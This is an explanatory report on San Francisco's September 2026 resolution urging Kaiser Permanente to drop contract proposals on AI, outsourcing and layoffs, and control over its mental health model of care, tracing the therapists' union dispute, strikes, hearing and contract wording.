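# San Francisco's 2026 resolution against Kaiser's contract proposals on AI and mental health care

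## Who are Kaiser and the NUHW, and why have they no contract?

On September 1, 2026, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, the city's eleven-member legislature, unanimously adopted a nonbinding resolution about a labor dispute to which the city is not a party. It urges Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and care provider based in Oakland, to withdraw three proposals it made in contract talks with its mental health therapists in Northern California. The therapists' union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), said in *Following Special Hearing, San Francisco Becomes First City to Pass Resolution* (2026) that the proposals would let Kaiser lay off therapists, send more patients to outside companies and use artificial intelligence (AI) in place of licensed professionals. Kaiser says that AI does not replace its clinicians or make decisions about care.

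When the supervisors voted, the therapists had worked for eleven months without a contract.

### The insurer and its therapists

Kaiser is a nonprofit health maintenance organization (HMO), which means it both insures people and provides their care. Most American health insurers instead pay independent doctors and hospitals to treat the people they insure. Kaiser's members pay premiums to its health plan and get most of their care from its own hospitals and from affiliated medical groups, which in Northern California means The Permanente Medical Group. Kaiser has about 12.6 million members in eight states and Washington, D.C., according to *Kaiser behavioral health workers plan 1-day strike*, a trade-press report from Becker's Behavioral Health. It insures 28 percent of San Francisco residents, according to a fact sheet the NUHW (2026) wrote for the supervisors.

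Under this arrangement, a therapist can easily talk to a patient's doctor or pharmacist. The therapists don't object to that. Molly Parsons, a Kaiser therapist, called the integrated system "an excellent model" in testimony that appears in NUHW's *San Francisco supervisors show support for Kaiser therapists at special hearing* (2026). But the same organization collects the premiums and decides how many therapists to employ. Kaiser also pays outside therapists to see some of its members and wants more freedom to do so.

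The NUHW represents about 2,400 Kaiser clinicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, the Central Valley and the Sacramento region. They include psychologists, clinical social workers, and marriage and family therapists, and they treat mental illness and addiction. In March 2026, the Associated Press reported in Newsday that they had an estimated 4.6 million patients. That would be about 1,900 patients per clinician, so the number is probably Kaiser's whole membership in the area.

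The union is much smaller than Kaiser, with 19,000 members in four states, about a quarter of them at Kaiser. Its therapists in Southern California bargain separately and went on strike to win a contract that runs through 2028, KPBS (2025) reported. That contract contains a sentence on AI that the northern therapists want in theirs, but Kaiser has refused to include it.

### How the bargaining works

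A union and an employer in the United States negotiate a contract that sets pay, hours and working conditions, usually for several years. They trade written proposals article by article. When the negotiators settle an article or the whole contract, they have a tentative agreement. The contract takes effect only after the union's members vote to ratify it.

If the old contract expires before the two sides agree on a new one, employees keep working. Federal labor law generally requires the employer to keep the old pay and conditions while talks continue. Both sides have to bargain in good faith, but neither has to accept anything the other proposes, and talks can go on for a long time.

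When the two sides get stuck, they can call in a mediator, whom Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026) describes as a "neutral third-party facilitator". A mediator can suggest terms but cannot impose them.

The union can also strike. The National Labor Relations Board, or NLRB, the federal agency that applies the law on unions in private companies, divides people who strike for a lawful purpose into two classes:

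- economic strikers, who want better terms from their employer
- unfair-labor-practice strikers, who protest against something their employer has done in breach of labor law.

An employer may permanently replace economic strikers but not workers striking over unfair labor practices. A union that believes it has a case will therefore usually file a charge with the NLRB and strike over the alleged violation. The strikers are protected from permanent replacement only if the employer did break the law, which a charge alone does not prove.

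An extra rule for hospitals and clinics, quoted in the NLRB's *NY State Nurses Assn* (2020), requires a union to give them at least ten days' written notice of a strike. Workers who walk out in support of somebody else's dispute are on a sympathy strike.

### The strike of 2022

Much of what Kaiser now wants to change dates from the last round of bargaining. The two sides had been negotiating since early 2021 to replace a contract that expired that September, according to Kaiser Permanente's *A message for our valued mental health therapists*. On August 15, 2022, about 2,000 therapists began a ten-week strike. KQED's *Kaiser Mental Health Workers Approve New Contract, Ending 10-Week Strike* (2022) reports that they described burnout, colleagues quitting, and patients sometimes waiting up to three months to see a therapist.

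The therapists had accepted Kaiser's wage offer before the strike began, but they still wanted more time for work outside appointments, such as answering patients' messages, planning treatment and calling social services. Just before the strike, Kaiser offered to raise the share of their week for this work from 15 to 18 percent. It told staff in *KP offers NUHW bargaining dates; extends last proposal* that it was keeping the offer open after the strike began.

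Darrell Steinberg, then mayor of Sacramento, stepped in to mediate. On October 18 the two sides jointly announced a tentative agreement, in Kaiser Permanente's *KP and NUHW reach tentative agreement* (2022), and the therapists ratified it that week by 1,561 votes to 36. The contract ran for four years, from September 2021 to September 2025. Its terms, as listed in NUHW's *Northern California Kaiser therapists win major gains as strike concludes* (2022), included:

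- raises of 4, 3, 3 and 3 percent with back pay, plus lump sums of 1 percent in the second and fourth years
- nearly two more hours a week for work outside appointments
- 90 minutes instead of 60 for the first assessment of a child
- a commitment by Kaiser to hire more therapists
- five joint committees on the model of care, meaning the rules by which Kaiser assesses, assigns, schedules and treats patients. Kaiser had to carry out and pay for what the committees recommended.

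The committees gave therapists a say in how Kaiser organizes care, which is a matter that employers usually keep to themselves.

During the strike, Kaiser cancelled 111,803 therapy appointments, according to state investigators whose findings NUHW cites in *Another Kaiser Strike?* (2026). The cancellations contributed to a $50 million fine. A union release from the following month gives the number as 11,803. The larger figure is more plausible because it works out to between five and six appointments a week for each striking therapist, whereas the smaller one would mean about six over the whole strike.

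### Talks from July 2025

Bargaining over the next contract began in July 2025. On August 26, Kaiser made three proposals and described them to staff the same day (Kaiser Permanente, 2025).

The first proposal would remove a fixed ratio of one new patient to five returning patients, which keeps room in the schedule for people already in treatment. Kaiser argued that it no longer needed the ratio because its larger outside network now let patients return within the ten days that state law requires. It also argued that the ratio could delay appointments.

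A second proposal concerned the time for work outside appointments. Kaiser wrote in April, in *Bargaining continues with key proposals on the table* (2026), that it would keep that time at 20 percent but no longer count hours spent in training or department meetings toward it. Kaiser acknowledged that most therapists would lose a little time as a result. Emma Olsen, a Kaiser psychiatrist and union steward, told the Associated Press that the aim was to have clinicians see more people for less time, "back to back to back".

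Kaiser also asked for the right to determine the model of care.

The union has a different list of objectionable proposals, the "Terrible Three", which consists of Kaiser's proposals on new technology, on layoffs and subcontracting (paying outside companies or clinicians to treat Kaiser patients), and on control of the model of care. Only the model of care is on both lists. Kaiser's summary of August 26 did not mention layoffs. But three days later, Kaiser Permanente's *Negotiations focus on patient access, therapist support* (2025) told staff that the union had asked about "updated language around reductions in force" in what Kaiser had presented that day.

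Kaiser turned down union proposals in the same week. It read some of them as implying that the union had a role in holding Kaiser to its legal duties, and said it did not need that in a contract.

The contract expired on September 30, 2025, with nothing to replace it. On January 29, 2026, the negotiators reached a tentative agreement on one article, about safety. It requires Kaiser to give clinicians its policy on workplace violence, the safety plans for their buildings, and its procedures for patients who pose a threat.

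### The strike of March 18, 2026

Union members had begun voting on a one-day strike that same week. When voting closed in February, 92 percent had authorized it, according to NUHW's *Kaiser Permanente Mental Health Therapists in Northern California and Central Valley Authorize* (2026).

The union based the strike on an unfair-labor-practice charge about triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and what kind. Licensed therapists used to do this by telephone. The union alleges that Kaiser changed the system without bargaining, so that many new patients now answer scripted questions from telephone staff or fill in an online questionnaire. Kaiser disputes this description of its processes.

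On March 4 Kaiser Permanente (2026) told staff that it had received notice of a 24-hour strike starting at 6 a.m. on March 18, so the union had given at least the ten days' notice that the law requires. About 2,400 therapists went on strike. KTVU's *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike* reports that some 23,000 Kaiser nurses joined them in a sympathy strike. The nurses belong to another union, the California Nurses Association, and their contract still had more than five months to run. Engineers also walked out, and there were picket lines in Oakland, Sacramento, Fresno, Santa Rosa and Santa Clara, according to the NUHW.

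The union told KTVU that the dispute was not about pay, and most of the public argument was about AI. Two days before the walkout, Kaiser Permanente (2026) told staff that the idea of replacing therapists with AI was "categorically untrue" and that its care teams remained at the center of decisions. The Associated Press reported that Kaiser was not then using AI for therapy, but that the union feared the technology would become good enough that Kaiser would want to. The picketers' complaint about triage concerned a change Kaiser had already made, while their complaint about therapy concerned what a contract lasting several years might allow Kaiser to do later.

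### The wage offer

Kaiser raised its wage offer slightly in February, from 17 to 17.5 percent over four years. By August the schedule was:

- 5 percent when the therapists ratify the contract
- 4.5 percent in October 2026, if they have ratified it by then
- 4 percent in October 2027
- 4 percent in October 2028.

The four raises compound, so together they would increase base pay by about 18.7 percent. Kaiser gives the example of a full-time therapist with a master's degree and seven years' experience, who could earn about $36,000 more a year by October 2028. That figure also includes step increases, which are raises for length of service under the existing pay scale.

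The offer is more generous than the 2022 contract, which gave 13 percent in raises and two lump sums over four years. It is less than the 21.5 percent that Kaiser agreed to with another group of its unions, covering more than 61,000 employees, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026).

The main catch is that the raises, unlike those in 2022, would not be retroactive, so therapists would get nothing extra for the months since September 2025. Kaiser estimates that the therapist in its example could have received up to $5,900 more by August 2026 if the union had accepted Kaiser's earlier proposals. Kaiser offers this as a reason to settle quickly. Delay also saves Kaiser the cost of the raises, though it has to deal with strikes.

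### Standstill and mediation

The negotiators met twice more in March, and the union presented counterproposals on wages and new technology. Kaiser said it was considering them. But it complained that after 31 sessions the union had not answered its comprehensive proposal, which covered every open article, or engaged with its proposals on the model of care, patient ratios and time outside appointments.

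Kaiser and the union held their 34th bargaining session on June 4, after a gap of about a month. Kaiser proposed a joint committee to advise on AI, and the union rejected it. A week later Kaiser Permanente (2026) told staff that progress was "at a standstill", that the union had brought no new proposals, and that both sides had agreed to mediation.

Kaiser and the union then disagreed about who was delaying the talks. In *An update on contract negotiations* (2026), Kaiser Permanente accused the union's leaders at the start of July of stalling. It said it was ready to begin as soon as possible, but that the union had refused any date before August. In *San Francisco Supervisors to Hold Special Hearing on Kaiser Contract Demands* (2026), NUHW said talks had been stalled since Kaiser made its "Terrible Three" proposals in the summer of 2025.

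Neither account quite fits the record of the talks. Since that summer, the two sides had settled the safety article and Kaiser had improved its wage offer. The union had also done some bargaining, since Kaiser itself reported the union's counterproposals in March. Kaiser's complaint about the mediation dates is more specific, and the union did not answer it in its releases of July 16 and July 27. But a delay of some weeks in the summer of 2026 cannot explain why there was no contract by then. Kaiser regards flexibility over staffing, scheduling and technology as a condition of any agreement, while the union sees it as a threat to its members' jobs and to gains they had struck for ten weeks to win.

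Mediation from August 11 to 14 produced no agreement, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *San Francisco urges Kaiser to drop behavioral health demands* (2026). At the end of the month, the two sides had no further dates scheduled. The therapists had authorized another strike, this one for three days, but had not announced a date.

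## What did the San Francisco supervisors decide?

The supervisors took up the dispute at the end of June 2026, about three weeks after Kaiser told its staff talks were at a standstill. Supervisor Chyanne Chen called for a hearing after several constituents, including Kaiser employees, complained about the company's approach, according to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*.

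On June 30 the board approved her motion by 11 votes to 0. Four colleagues had sponsored it with her: Rafael Mandelman, who is the board's president, Shamann Walton, Myrna Melgar and Jackie Fielder. Under the motion, which appears in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Committee of the Whole* (2026), the hearing would examine what Kaiser's bargaining proposals could mean for:

- San Francisco residents and city employees who have Kaiser coverage
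- the behavioral health clinicians who work for Kaiser
- professional standards in behavioral health care.

The board chose to hold the hearing as a "Committee of the Whole" so that all eleven supervisors could hear and question the witnesses. Committees of three or five supervisors usually hold the board's hearings. The supervisors asked the union and the chief executives of Kaiser's health plan and The Permanente Medical Group to report. Kaiser declined the request.

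### Kaiser's letter of July 16

Kaiser instead sent a letter from Abhishek Dosi, the senior vice president who manages its operations in the area, and Monica Kendrick, physician-in-chief of its San Francisco hospital. *Director’s Report* (Guillen, 2026) reproduces the letter in full. Rey Guillen heads the San Francisco Health Service System, which arranges health coverage for city employees and retirees.

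Much of the letter is about access to care. Kaiser wrote that it had invested more than $2 billion in mental health care since 2020 and had more than 35,000 employed and contracted providers in its California network. Most of these are presumably outside contractors, since the NUHW has fewer than 4,700 members at Kaiser. Kaiser also wrote that members get non-urgent appointments within about six days on average, and urgent ones within 48 hours. Some patients could still wait weeks, as clinicians described at the hearing, even if the average is six days. Kaiser did not say whether the average includes follow-up sessions or only first appointments.

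Kaiser denied that it lets AI decide on patients' care, take over from licensed clinicians or deliver therapy in a therapist's place. It said it was evaluating tools that could reduce paperwork and help patients find the right care. It also repeated its offer of a joint AI committee.

These assurances cover Kaiser's current practices but not what a new contract would allow. Dosi and Kendrick came closer to addressing that near the end of the letter, where they wrote that technology should support the mental health profession, "not replace it". Kaiser has refused to put similar wording in the northern contract.

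In the letter, Kaiser called wages a critical issue and described its offer as competitive with the market. It did not discuss the other two proposals the supervisors were about to examine, one on layoffs and subcontracting and one on control of the model of care.

### The city as a Kaiser customer

San Francisco has a financial interest in the quality of Kaiser's care. The city, its school district and other public employers paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums in 2025 to cover more than 39,000 employees and retirees, KQED reported, citing the Health Service System. That is about $13,000 per employee or retiree, though the premiums presumably also cover many spouses and children.

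Kaiser gave a much larger number in its letter, 69,000 "employees of the City and County", and Becker's Behavioral Health repeated it. The two numbers probably count different people. If the 69,000 includes family members, Kaiser would cover about 1.8 people for every employee or retiree, which is plausible, but it would have been wrong to call them all employees. This is an inference, because Guillen did not comment on the number when he forwarded the letter.

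Whichever number is right, the city makes up a small part of Kaiser's business. Even 69,000 people would be about half a percent of its members.

The supervisors have a say in this purchase because they approve the health plans that the city offers. On July 21, the same day they heard the therapists' complaints at the Kaiser hearing, they gave final approval to the ordinance on plans and rates for 2027. The plans include a Kaiser HMO, so the vote renewed the city's business with Kaiser. According to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Agenda* (2026), the ordinance needed nine votes and was among the routine items that the board passes together, without separate discussion unless a member asks for it. Three votes against it would have blocked it, but would also have held up the plans of the city's other insurers.

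Supervisor Connie Chan had used the city's position as a buyer of health insurance in a milder way. In May she asked the Health Service System how often each of its health plans denies prior authorization, the approval that some treatments require in advance. The agency sent her a revised report on July 21, and she said she wanted its board to keep monitoring the data. Her inquiry covered all the city's insurers and was not specific to mental health.

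### The hearing of July 21

The NUHW had announced two panels of witnesses, all of whom it presented as critics of Kaiser's proposals. The first panel would have Kaiser clinicians. The second would have a Kaiser nurse from the California Nurses Association and two outside experts, Jasmine Smith of the National Association of Social Workers' California chapter and Linda Michaels, a psychologist who chairs the advocacy group Psychotherapy Action Network. Kaiser was absent, so the supervisors could not put the criticisms to anyone who had written the proposals.

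Of the three Kaiser therapists who discussed the proposals, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker in Oakland, made the most direct claim about Kaiser's intentions. She said the therapists had asked Kaiser's negotiators "flat out" whether Kaiser planned to replace them, and the negotiators replied that "they wanted that flexibility", according to KALW's *AI use in mental health care centered in Kaiser contract fight* (2026). This is one side's account of a private conversation. Kaiser told KALW that it disagreed with the clinicians' statements, but the station did not report a specific denial of this claim. Wanting the freedom to replace therapists also doesn't mean that Kaiser plans to do so. Still, her account fits Kaiser's refusal to promise in the contract that it won't.

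Marcucci-Morris also told the supervisors that she had seen AI make errors in patient care at work. KQED reported no example, so it is unclear which tool she meant or how serious the errors were. She argued that algorithms used for triage miss things that trained people notice, and that Kaiser was breaking the law by using them at intake. The union had filed a complaint with regulators about this the day before.

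Tianna Lui, a Kaiser therapist in San Francisco, said some of her LGBTQ+ patients had told her they waited a very long time to find a clinician with her background, NUHW reported. She argued that triage without a human makes it harder to find such a match, because patients in effect get one option to take or leave.

Molly Parsons told the supervisors that Kaiser "clearly wants to radically downsize" its mental health staff and rely more on apps and outside vendors. She also said the outsourcing proposal contradicted Kaiser's advertising, which says that a member's doctors, pharmacists and therapists all work together. Her first claim is a prediction about what Kaiser would do with its new powers. The second follows more directly from the proposal, since a patient whom Kaiser sends to an outside company loses some of the benefit of having everyone in one organization.

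Michaels accepted that Kaiser's policies might save money at first but expected them to create "new and higher costs in the long term". The union's account of her testimony doesn't include an estimate of the savings or the costs. Other witnesses warned that Kaiser could send patients to outside companies that use chatbots, which Kaiser denies.

Several supervisors were annoyed that Kaiser had stayed away. Walton called it "extremely disrespectful", and Chen said she was shocked and very disappointed. Mandelman said Kaiser's absence suggested to him that the workers' account was "pretty accurate", and added that the city did not want to put its employees and retirees in a situation where they could not get the care they needed.

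His inference is weak because mediation was due to begin three weeks later, and a company in the middle of bargaining has reasons to avoid public questioning even if its critics are wrong. Kaiser's letter is better evidence, because Kaiser could have used it to explain why it wanted more freedom to lay off therapists but chose not to.

### The resolution of September 1

Chen told the hearing that she would introduce a resolution the following week. According to KQED, she planned to demand that Kaiser back off its proposal to refer more patients to outside contractors and agree to contract language stating that it will use AI to help therapists, not replace them. All eleven supervisors supported the resolution that the board adopted on September 1, which also opposed Kaiser's proposal on the model of care.

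This account of the resolution relies on the summary by Becker's Behavioral Health, which drew on a report from the board, and on the union's press release, rather than on the text of the resolution itself. According to Becker's, the supervisors objected to three provisions:

- **New technology.** Kaiser would have total authority over the use of AI. It has also rejected language under which new technology would only support staff therapists, not replace them.
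- **Layoffs and subcontracting.** The contract now prohibits layoffs that result from subcontracting. Kaiser would replace this with language that expressly allows them and sets out severance packages.
- **Model of care.** Kaiser would have sole discretion to set or change how it organizes and delivers behavioral health care, with no requirement to work with therapists on it.

In a resolution quoted by the NUHW, the supervisors called on Kaiser to "withdraw its ‘Terrible Three’ contract demands and negotiate in good faith". They wanted an agreement that maintains clinicians' "appropriate clinical authority" and preserves Kaiser's integrated system.

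The supervisors borrowed the nickname that the union, NUHW, uses for the proposals, and the rest of their demand is also close to the union's case. In its fact sheet for the hearing, *Kaiser’s Contract Demands Threaten Quality of Behavioral Healthcare* (2026), NUHW had argued that therapists would have to surrender their "clinical authority" and that Kaiser would cut behavioral health off from its "integrated healthcare system". The supervisors heard mainly from the union and its allies at the hearing before the vote, so their vote adds political support to the union's claims about the proposals but little independent evidence for them.

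News reports differed on what the board had asked for. KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI* described one of the three demands as allowing Kaiser to refer more patients to AI therapy platforms, in which a chatbot delivers some or all of the therapy. Becker's mentions no such provision. KALW may have combined the subcontracting proposal with the witnesses' warning about companies that use chatbots. If so, Kaiser has not explicitly asked to refer patients to chatbots, though its proposals might permit it.

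The supervisors' demand is about contract terms. Kaiser could withdraw all three proposals and keep using the note-taking software and online questionnaire it already has. Local News Matters reported that the supervisors had urged Kaiser to limit its use of AI in mental health services, which is a fair description of their aim but not of the demand.

The union called San Francisco the first city to pass a resolution against these demands. That claim covers only the current demands, as the city's Board of Supervisors had already backed Kaiser's mental health clinicians in a 2019 resolution during an earlier contract dispute.

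The board also routinely considers resolutions urging others to act. On the day of the Kaiser hearing, its agenda included one asking Congress to have Medicare cover acupuncturists' services and another supporting a state bill against surveillance pricing. Supervisors can vote for these without spending money or changing a city program. A unanimous vote therefore shows that no supervisor wanted to be seen defending Kaiser's proposals, but not how much any supervisor would do to stop them.

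### Kaiser's response

After the vote, Kaiser told KALW that it "does not use AI to make clinical decisions or replace licensed clinicians", nearly what it had written in July. It did not say that it would withdraw or change anything.

Kaiser's longer statement, to Becker's Behavioral Health, was mainly about the e-visit, the online questionnaire for members who seek mental health care. Kaiser said that therapists and NUHW representatives had helped develop it, that it was only one way of getting care, and that every screen shows a phone number for reaching a live person. Kaiser denied that the tool relies on AI for diagnoses, clinical decisions or judgments about medical necessity. It also said it disagreed with the union's description of its processes and remained focused on reaching a fair agreement.

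Kaiser's reply addresses the complaint about triage better than it addresses the resolution, because the supervisors had objected to what three provisions would let Kaiser do, and Kaiser described a tool it already uses. Becker's also reported that Kaiser "said" it was using AI to record therapy sessions and screen patients. That appears to be a mistake, because the sentence closely follows the union's press release, in which the union said that algorithms, not AI, screen patients.

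Lui welcomed the resolution as "important validation" that the public supported the therapists. She told KALW that the vote mattered beyond San Francisco because Kaiser is large enough to influence the whole profession. By then, Kaiser's nurses, who were negotiating their own contract, were raising similar objections. Around the time of the vote, they picketed 22 California hospitals over staffing, pay and the use of AI in patient care.

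## What would Kaiser's three proposals allow?

The old contract gave Kaiser's therapists weaker protection against AI and outsourcing than the union and some news reports suggest, and Kaiser's proposals would remove most of that protection. The old wording appears in NUHW's *Integrated Behavioral Health Services Collective Bargaining Agreement*. Only short phrases of Kaiser's proposed wording are public, most of them quoted in the union's fact sheet for the supervisors.

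The exact words matter because of how the union enforces a contract. If the union thinks Kaiser has broken the contract, it can file a grievance, a formal complaint that goes through up to three rounds of talks with managers. If the talks fail, the union can take the complaint to an arbitrator, a neutral outsider whose decision binds both sides. In return, the therapists agree not to strike while the contract is in force. An arbitrator cannot add to or change the contract's terms, so the union has a weak case unless it can point to a clause that Kaiser has broken.

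### Control over new technology

The old contract has no article on new technology. It has a short section on telehealth, under which the choice between a remote and an in-person appointment should depend on factors such as clinical judgment, the patient's preference and operational need. The contract forbids Kaiser to use volunteer programs to displace employees the union represents, but no article forbids it to use software to do so.

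The union tried to fill this gap in the first week of bargaining by proposing an article that called for collaboration on new technology and safeguards against AI replacing jobs, according to an update NUHW wrote for its members. The company eventually answered with a counterproposal that, by the union's account, gave Kaiser "sole discretion to implement any technological change", even one that would eliminate jobs.

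That is the union's description. Kaiser has not published the clause, and its wording may differ. A summary of the resolution in Becker's Behavioral Health agrees with the union's description, but the supervisors probably got their information from the union.

Because Kaiser's proposal is a reply to the union's, withdrawing it would not by itself give the therapists what they want. The contract would go back to having no article on technology. The union would still have to persuade Kaiser to add a promise, like the one in Southern California, that AI will assist therapists and not replace them.

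Kaiser's clause would probably still be worse for the union than no clause. Federal labor law generally requires an employer to bargain before it changes working conditions, unless the union has given up that right in the contract. The union's charge about triage, over which the therapists went on strike in March, is based on this rule. If the contract gave Kaiser sole discretion over technology, Kaiser could cite the clause in answer to a similar charge. Kaiser could already make a similar argument under the old contract, in which both sides acknowledge that they have bargained fully over every proper subject, but that argument is weaker when nobody had discussed the technology in question.

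Kaiser Permanente wrote to staff in April that laws, regulations and technology change, and that it would not be "prudent or productive" to accept language that limits its ability to adapt. This concern is reasonable, because the contract would last about four years and a badly worded ban could block software that therapists would like to have. It is a less convincing objection to the sentence the union wants, which would still let Kaiser introduce tools that help therapists.

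Ilana Marcucci-Morris's account that Kaiser's negotiators wanted "flexibility" to replace therapists also appears in the fact sheet NUHW wrote three weeks before the hearing. Both versions come from the union's side, but they are plausible because Kaiser's own messages also give flexibility as the main reason for the proposals.

If the contract lets Kaiser replace therapists with AI, its managers could do so in 2028. Kaiser denies any such plan and may be telling the truth, but later managers would not be bound by what their predecessors intended in 2026.

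### Layoffs and subcontracting

Becker's describes the old contract as prohibiting layoffs that result from subcontracting. The actual ban is narrower. It is a single sentence in a section about therapists' schedules, which works like this:

- Kaiser schedules one new patient for every five appointments with returning patients.
- If Kaiser cannot keep to this ratio for more than a month, it intends to refer patients elsewhere until it can. It alone decides whether to use providers outside Kaiser.
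- Such referrals "will not result in the elimination of bargaining unit positions", meaning jobs that the union represents.
- If the referrals go on for more than three months, Kaiser will adjust staffing in the department as needed, unless the cause is temporary.

The ban therefore covers referrals that Kaiser makes to restore the ratio. The section applies only to individual and family therapy in Kaiser's psychiatry departments. It excludes services such as addiction medicine, triage and crisis work.

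A separate clause lets Kaiser assign patients to outside providers when it has no appointments within the legal time limits, and it contains no promise about jobs. The union's fact sheet describes the ban as if it covered all use of outside therapists to meet those limits. The union would have to argue for that reading, and an arbitrator might agree, since the paragraph with the ban opens by giving "ongoing adequate access" as its purpose.

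Elsewhere, the old contract plainly allows layoffs. Its article on management rights includes the right to lay people off, and another article sets out the procedure:

- Kaiser gives the union 60 days' notice and negotiates the effects on staff.
- It gives full-time and part-time employees at least two weeks' notice, or pay instead.
- It goes by seniority within each facility and job classification, except where it needs a skill that a more senior clinician could not acquire in a reasonable time.
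- For a year, it offers laid-off staff the first suitable vacancy at the facility they came from.

This proposal would mainly reverse the ban. According to the fact sheet, Kaiser would replace the ban with language allowing its use of "outside providers" to "result in the elimination" of its therapists' jobs. Kaiser would also set severance packages, which would help therapists who lost their jobs, since the old layoff procedure provides no more than two weeks' pay in place of notice.

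Kaiser disputes that this is new. In March, it told staff that the union's claim about layoffs relied on language that had been in Kaiser's labor contracts "for decades", and on assumptions about Kaiser's other proposals. It did not identify the language. If it meant the general right to lay people off, that right is in the old contract, but the union is objecting to something else. If it meant that Kaiser's contracts with other unions already allow layoffs because of subcontracting, the clause would be normal for Kaiser but still a change for these therapists.

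Kaiser's stated reasons support greater use of outside therapists better than they support layoffs. Kaiser wrote in early March that it wants to use its outside network "without constraint" so that patients get care when and where they need it. A month later, it told staff that demand for mental health care had grown faster than the supply of clinicians. A shortage is a good reason to refer patients to outside therapists but a poor reason to seek permission to cut its own. Kaiser may be worried that, as long as it refers some patients out, the union could blame those referrals for any job cuts, but it did not make that argument in either message.

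The layoff proposal also overlaps with Kaiser's plan to abolish the ratio of new to returning patients. The ban on cutting jobs applies to referrals that restore the ratio, so without a ratio the ban would have no effect even if it stayed in the contract. This may be why the union responded to Kaiser's August 2025 proposals with questions about reductions in force.

### Control of the model of care

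Kaiser's proposals, as quoted by NUHW, would allow it to "determine or modify the behavioral health operating and clinical models of care" at its "sole discretion". The operating model presumably includes staffing, scheduling and the use of outside providers. The clinical model presumably includes the kind of treatment Kaiser offers for a given condition and who provides it.

Under the old contract, Kaiser had to consult therapists on such matters but rarely had to do what they wanted. Local committees of managers and therapists could make recommendations, which managers had to consider. The union could not seek arbitration over the issues these committees discussed. Another body of up to twelve people, half chosen by the union, advised Kaiser on treatments but could make recommendations only by consensus.

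The five committees that came out of the 2022 strike had more power. Each had three therapists and three managers, and between 60 and 150 days to make recommendations on one subject:

- first appointments at Connect 2 Care, a Kaiser intake service
- case management
- specialized treatment programs, including for trauma and personality disorders
- first appointments for children
- crisis care.

But Kaiser had to carry out only their "mutual recommendations", which needed the managers' agreement, so the therapists could not impose anything on Kaiser.

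The union says the new clause would end any requirement for Kaiser to work with therapists on improving care. This seems right unless Kaiser keeps the committees in another part of the contract. The union also argues that therapists would have to give up the clinical authority they need to do their jobs. That goes further than the quoted words, because Kaiser could control the model of care without controlling what a therapist does in a session, and therapists would keep the duties that come with their state licenses. Kaiser could still limit their judgment indirectly, for example by deciding which patients see a therapist.

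In August 2025, Kaiser said it needed the clause because the existing contract "restricts our ability to evolve our model of care", and promised to keep meeting all legal standards. The committees can't have been much of a restriction if managers could block their recommendations. Kaiser more likely meant the ratio, the time set aside for work outside appointments, and the conditions on outside referrals, but it has proposed to change or remove those directly. The clause would therefore matter most for changes that Kaiser hasn't yet proposed.

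In 2022, Kaiser was more positive about working with therapists to improve care. Three days before that year's strike, it had reached a tentative agreement on the model of care. Kaiser Permanente's *KP-NUHW bargaining update, Aug. 12, 2022* (2022) described therapists and managers "working collaboratively" to find and introduce better treatments, to patients' benefit. In its messages of August 2025 and April 2026, Kaiser argued for more flexibility but gave no example of a committee that had delayed or prevented an improvement.

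Therapists in Southern California may already have accepted something similar to the sole discretion Kaiser is demanding, although the union's fact sheet presents the demand as a first. Kaiser Permanente (2025) wrote in its summary of their contract that the agreement allows it to change its model of behavioral health care. It is unclear whether the contract also gives Kaiser sole discretion. If the two clauses are alike, the southern therapists gave Kaiser freedom over the model of care in a contract that also included a promise on AI, while Kaiser is asking the northern therapists for the same freedom without offering that promise.

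### Has Kaiser asked to use AI therapy platforms?

Of four accounts of Kaiser's demands, only the one from KALW lists AI therapy platforms among them:

| Source | AI | Outside care and layoffs | Model of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| KALW | Refer more patients to AI therapy platforms | Outsource care | Exclude therapists from clinical decision-making |
| Becker's Behavioral Health | Have total authority over the use of AI | Allow layoffs that result from subcontracting | Have sole discretion over models of care |
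| Local News Matters | Replace therapists with AI | Lay off clinicians | Leave clinicians out of decisions on models of care |
| NUHW | Refuse to promise that AI will not replace therapists | Allow layoffs that result from the use of outside providers | Have sole discretion over models of care |

KALW mentions platforms where the other three accounts mention the technology proposal, so it was probably describing that proposal and not a fourth one. None of the phrases the union has quoted from Kaiser's proposals mentions a chatbot, an app or an AI therapy platform. The full text might, but then the union would have had strong reason to quote that part.

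The claim seems to come from reading the proposals together, as does the experts' warning about chatbot companies, which KQED reported from the July hearing. The union similarly warns in its fact sheet that Kaiser's proposals would "set the stage" for pushing patients onto "AI-based protocols". These are predictions about how Kaiser could use the powers it would gain.

The prediction is reasonable as a reading of what the proposals permit. The model-of-care clause could let Kaiser make an outside company's chatbot the normal treatment for some patients, and the layoff clause could let it cut therapists' jobs as a result. Kaiser might not need the technology clause, since the outside company would run the chatbot.

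Kaiser's mental health page already directs members to some digital help, according to a document on the website of the California Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC), the state regulator of health plans. Members can use the page to schedule appointments and to find self-care apps and round-the-clock emotional support from Headspace, a company best known for its meditation app. Offering an app alongside appointments is different from sending a patient to a chatbot instead of a therapist.

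### A hypothetical case: a chatbot for mild anxiety

Suppose that in 2028 Kaiser decides new patients with mild anxiety will start with eight weeks on an outside company's chatbot and see a therapist only if they don't improve. A year later, one clinic needs fewer therapists, so Kaiser closes five of the clinic's forty positions. Kaiser has announced no such plan, and state law might not allow it. The example is meant only to show what the union could contest under each contract.

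If Kaiser sent patients to the chatbot while the clinic had timely appointments, the union could file a grievance under the old contract, which mentions outside referrals only for when the clinic has no timely appointments or the ratio has slipped. Kaiser would reply that being allowed to refer patients in those situations doesn't forbid it from referring them in others. The union could also argue that a chatbot is not a "provider". This may be its better argument, because the contract uses the word for people, as in "a provider who works 40 hours per week".

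Under the proposed contract, Kaiser could answer that starting these patients on a chatbot is part of its model of care, over which it has sole discretion. The union might argue that replacing a clinician with software is not a "model of care." But an arbitrator who cannot change the contract's terms would probably accept Kaiser's reading.

**Closing the five positions.** The old ban on cutting jobs would clearly apply if Kaiser had sent the patients away to restore the ratio, but here it sent them away because it preferred the chatbot. The union might lose, because it would have to persuade an arbitrator that the ban also covers these referrals and that the referrals, rather than something like a budget cut, caused the closures. Under the proposed contract, the union would have almost no argument, because Kaiser would have express permission to eliminate jobs as a result of using outside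 providers. The union could still check that Kaiser paid the severance it owed and, if the old layoff procedure remained, that it gave notice and followed seniority.

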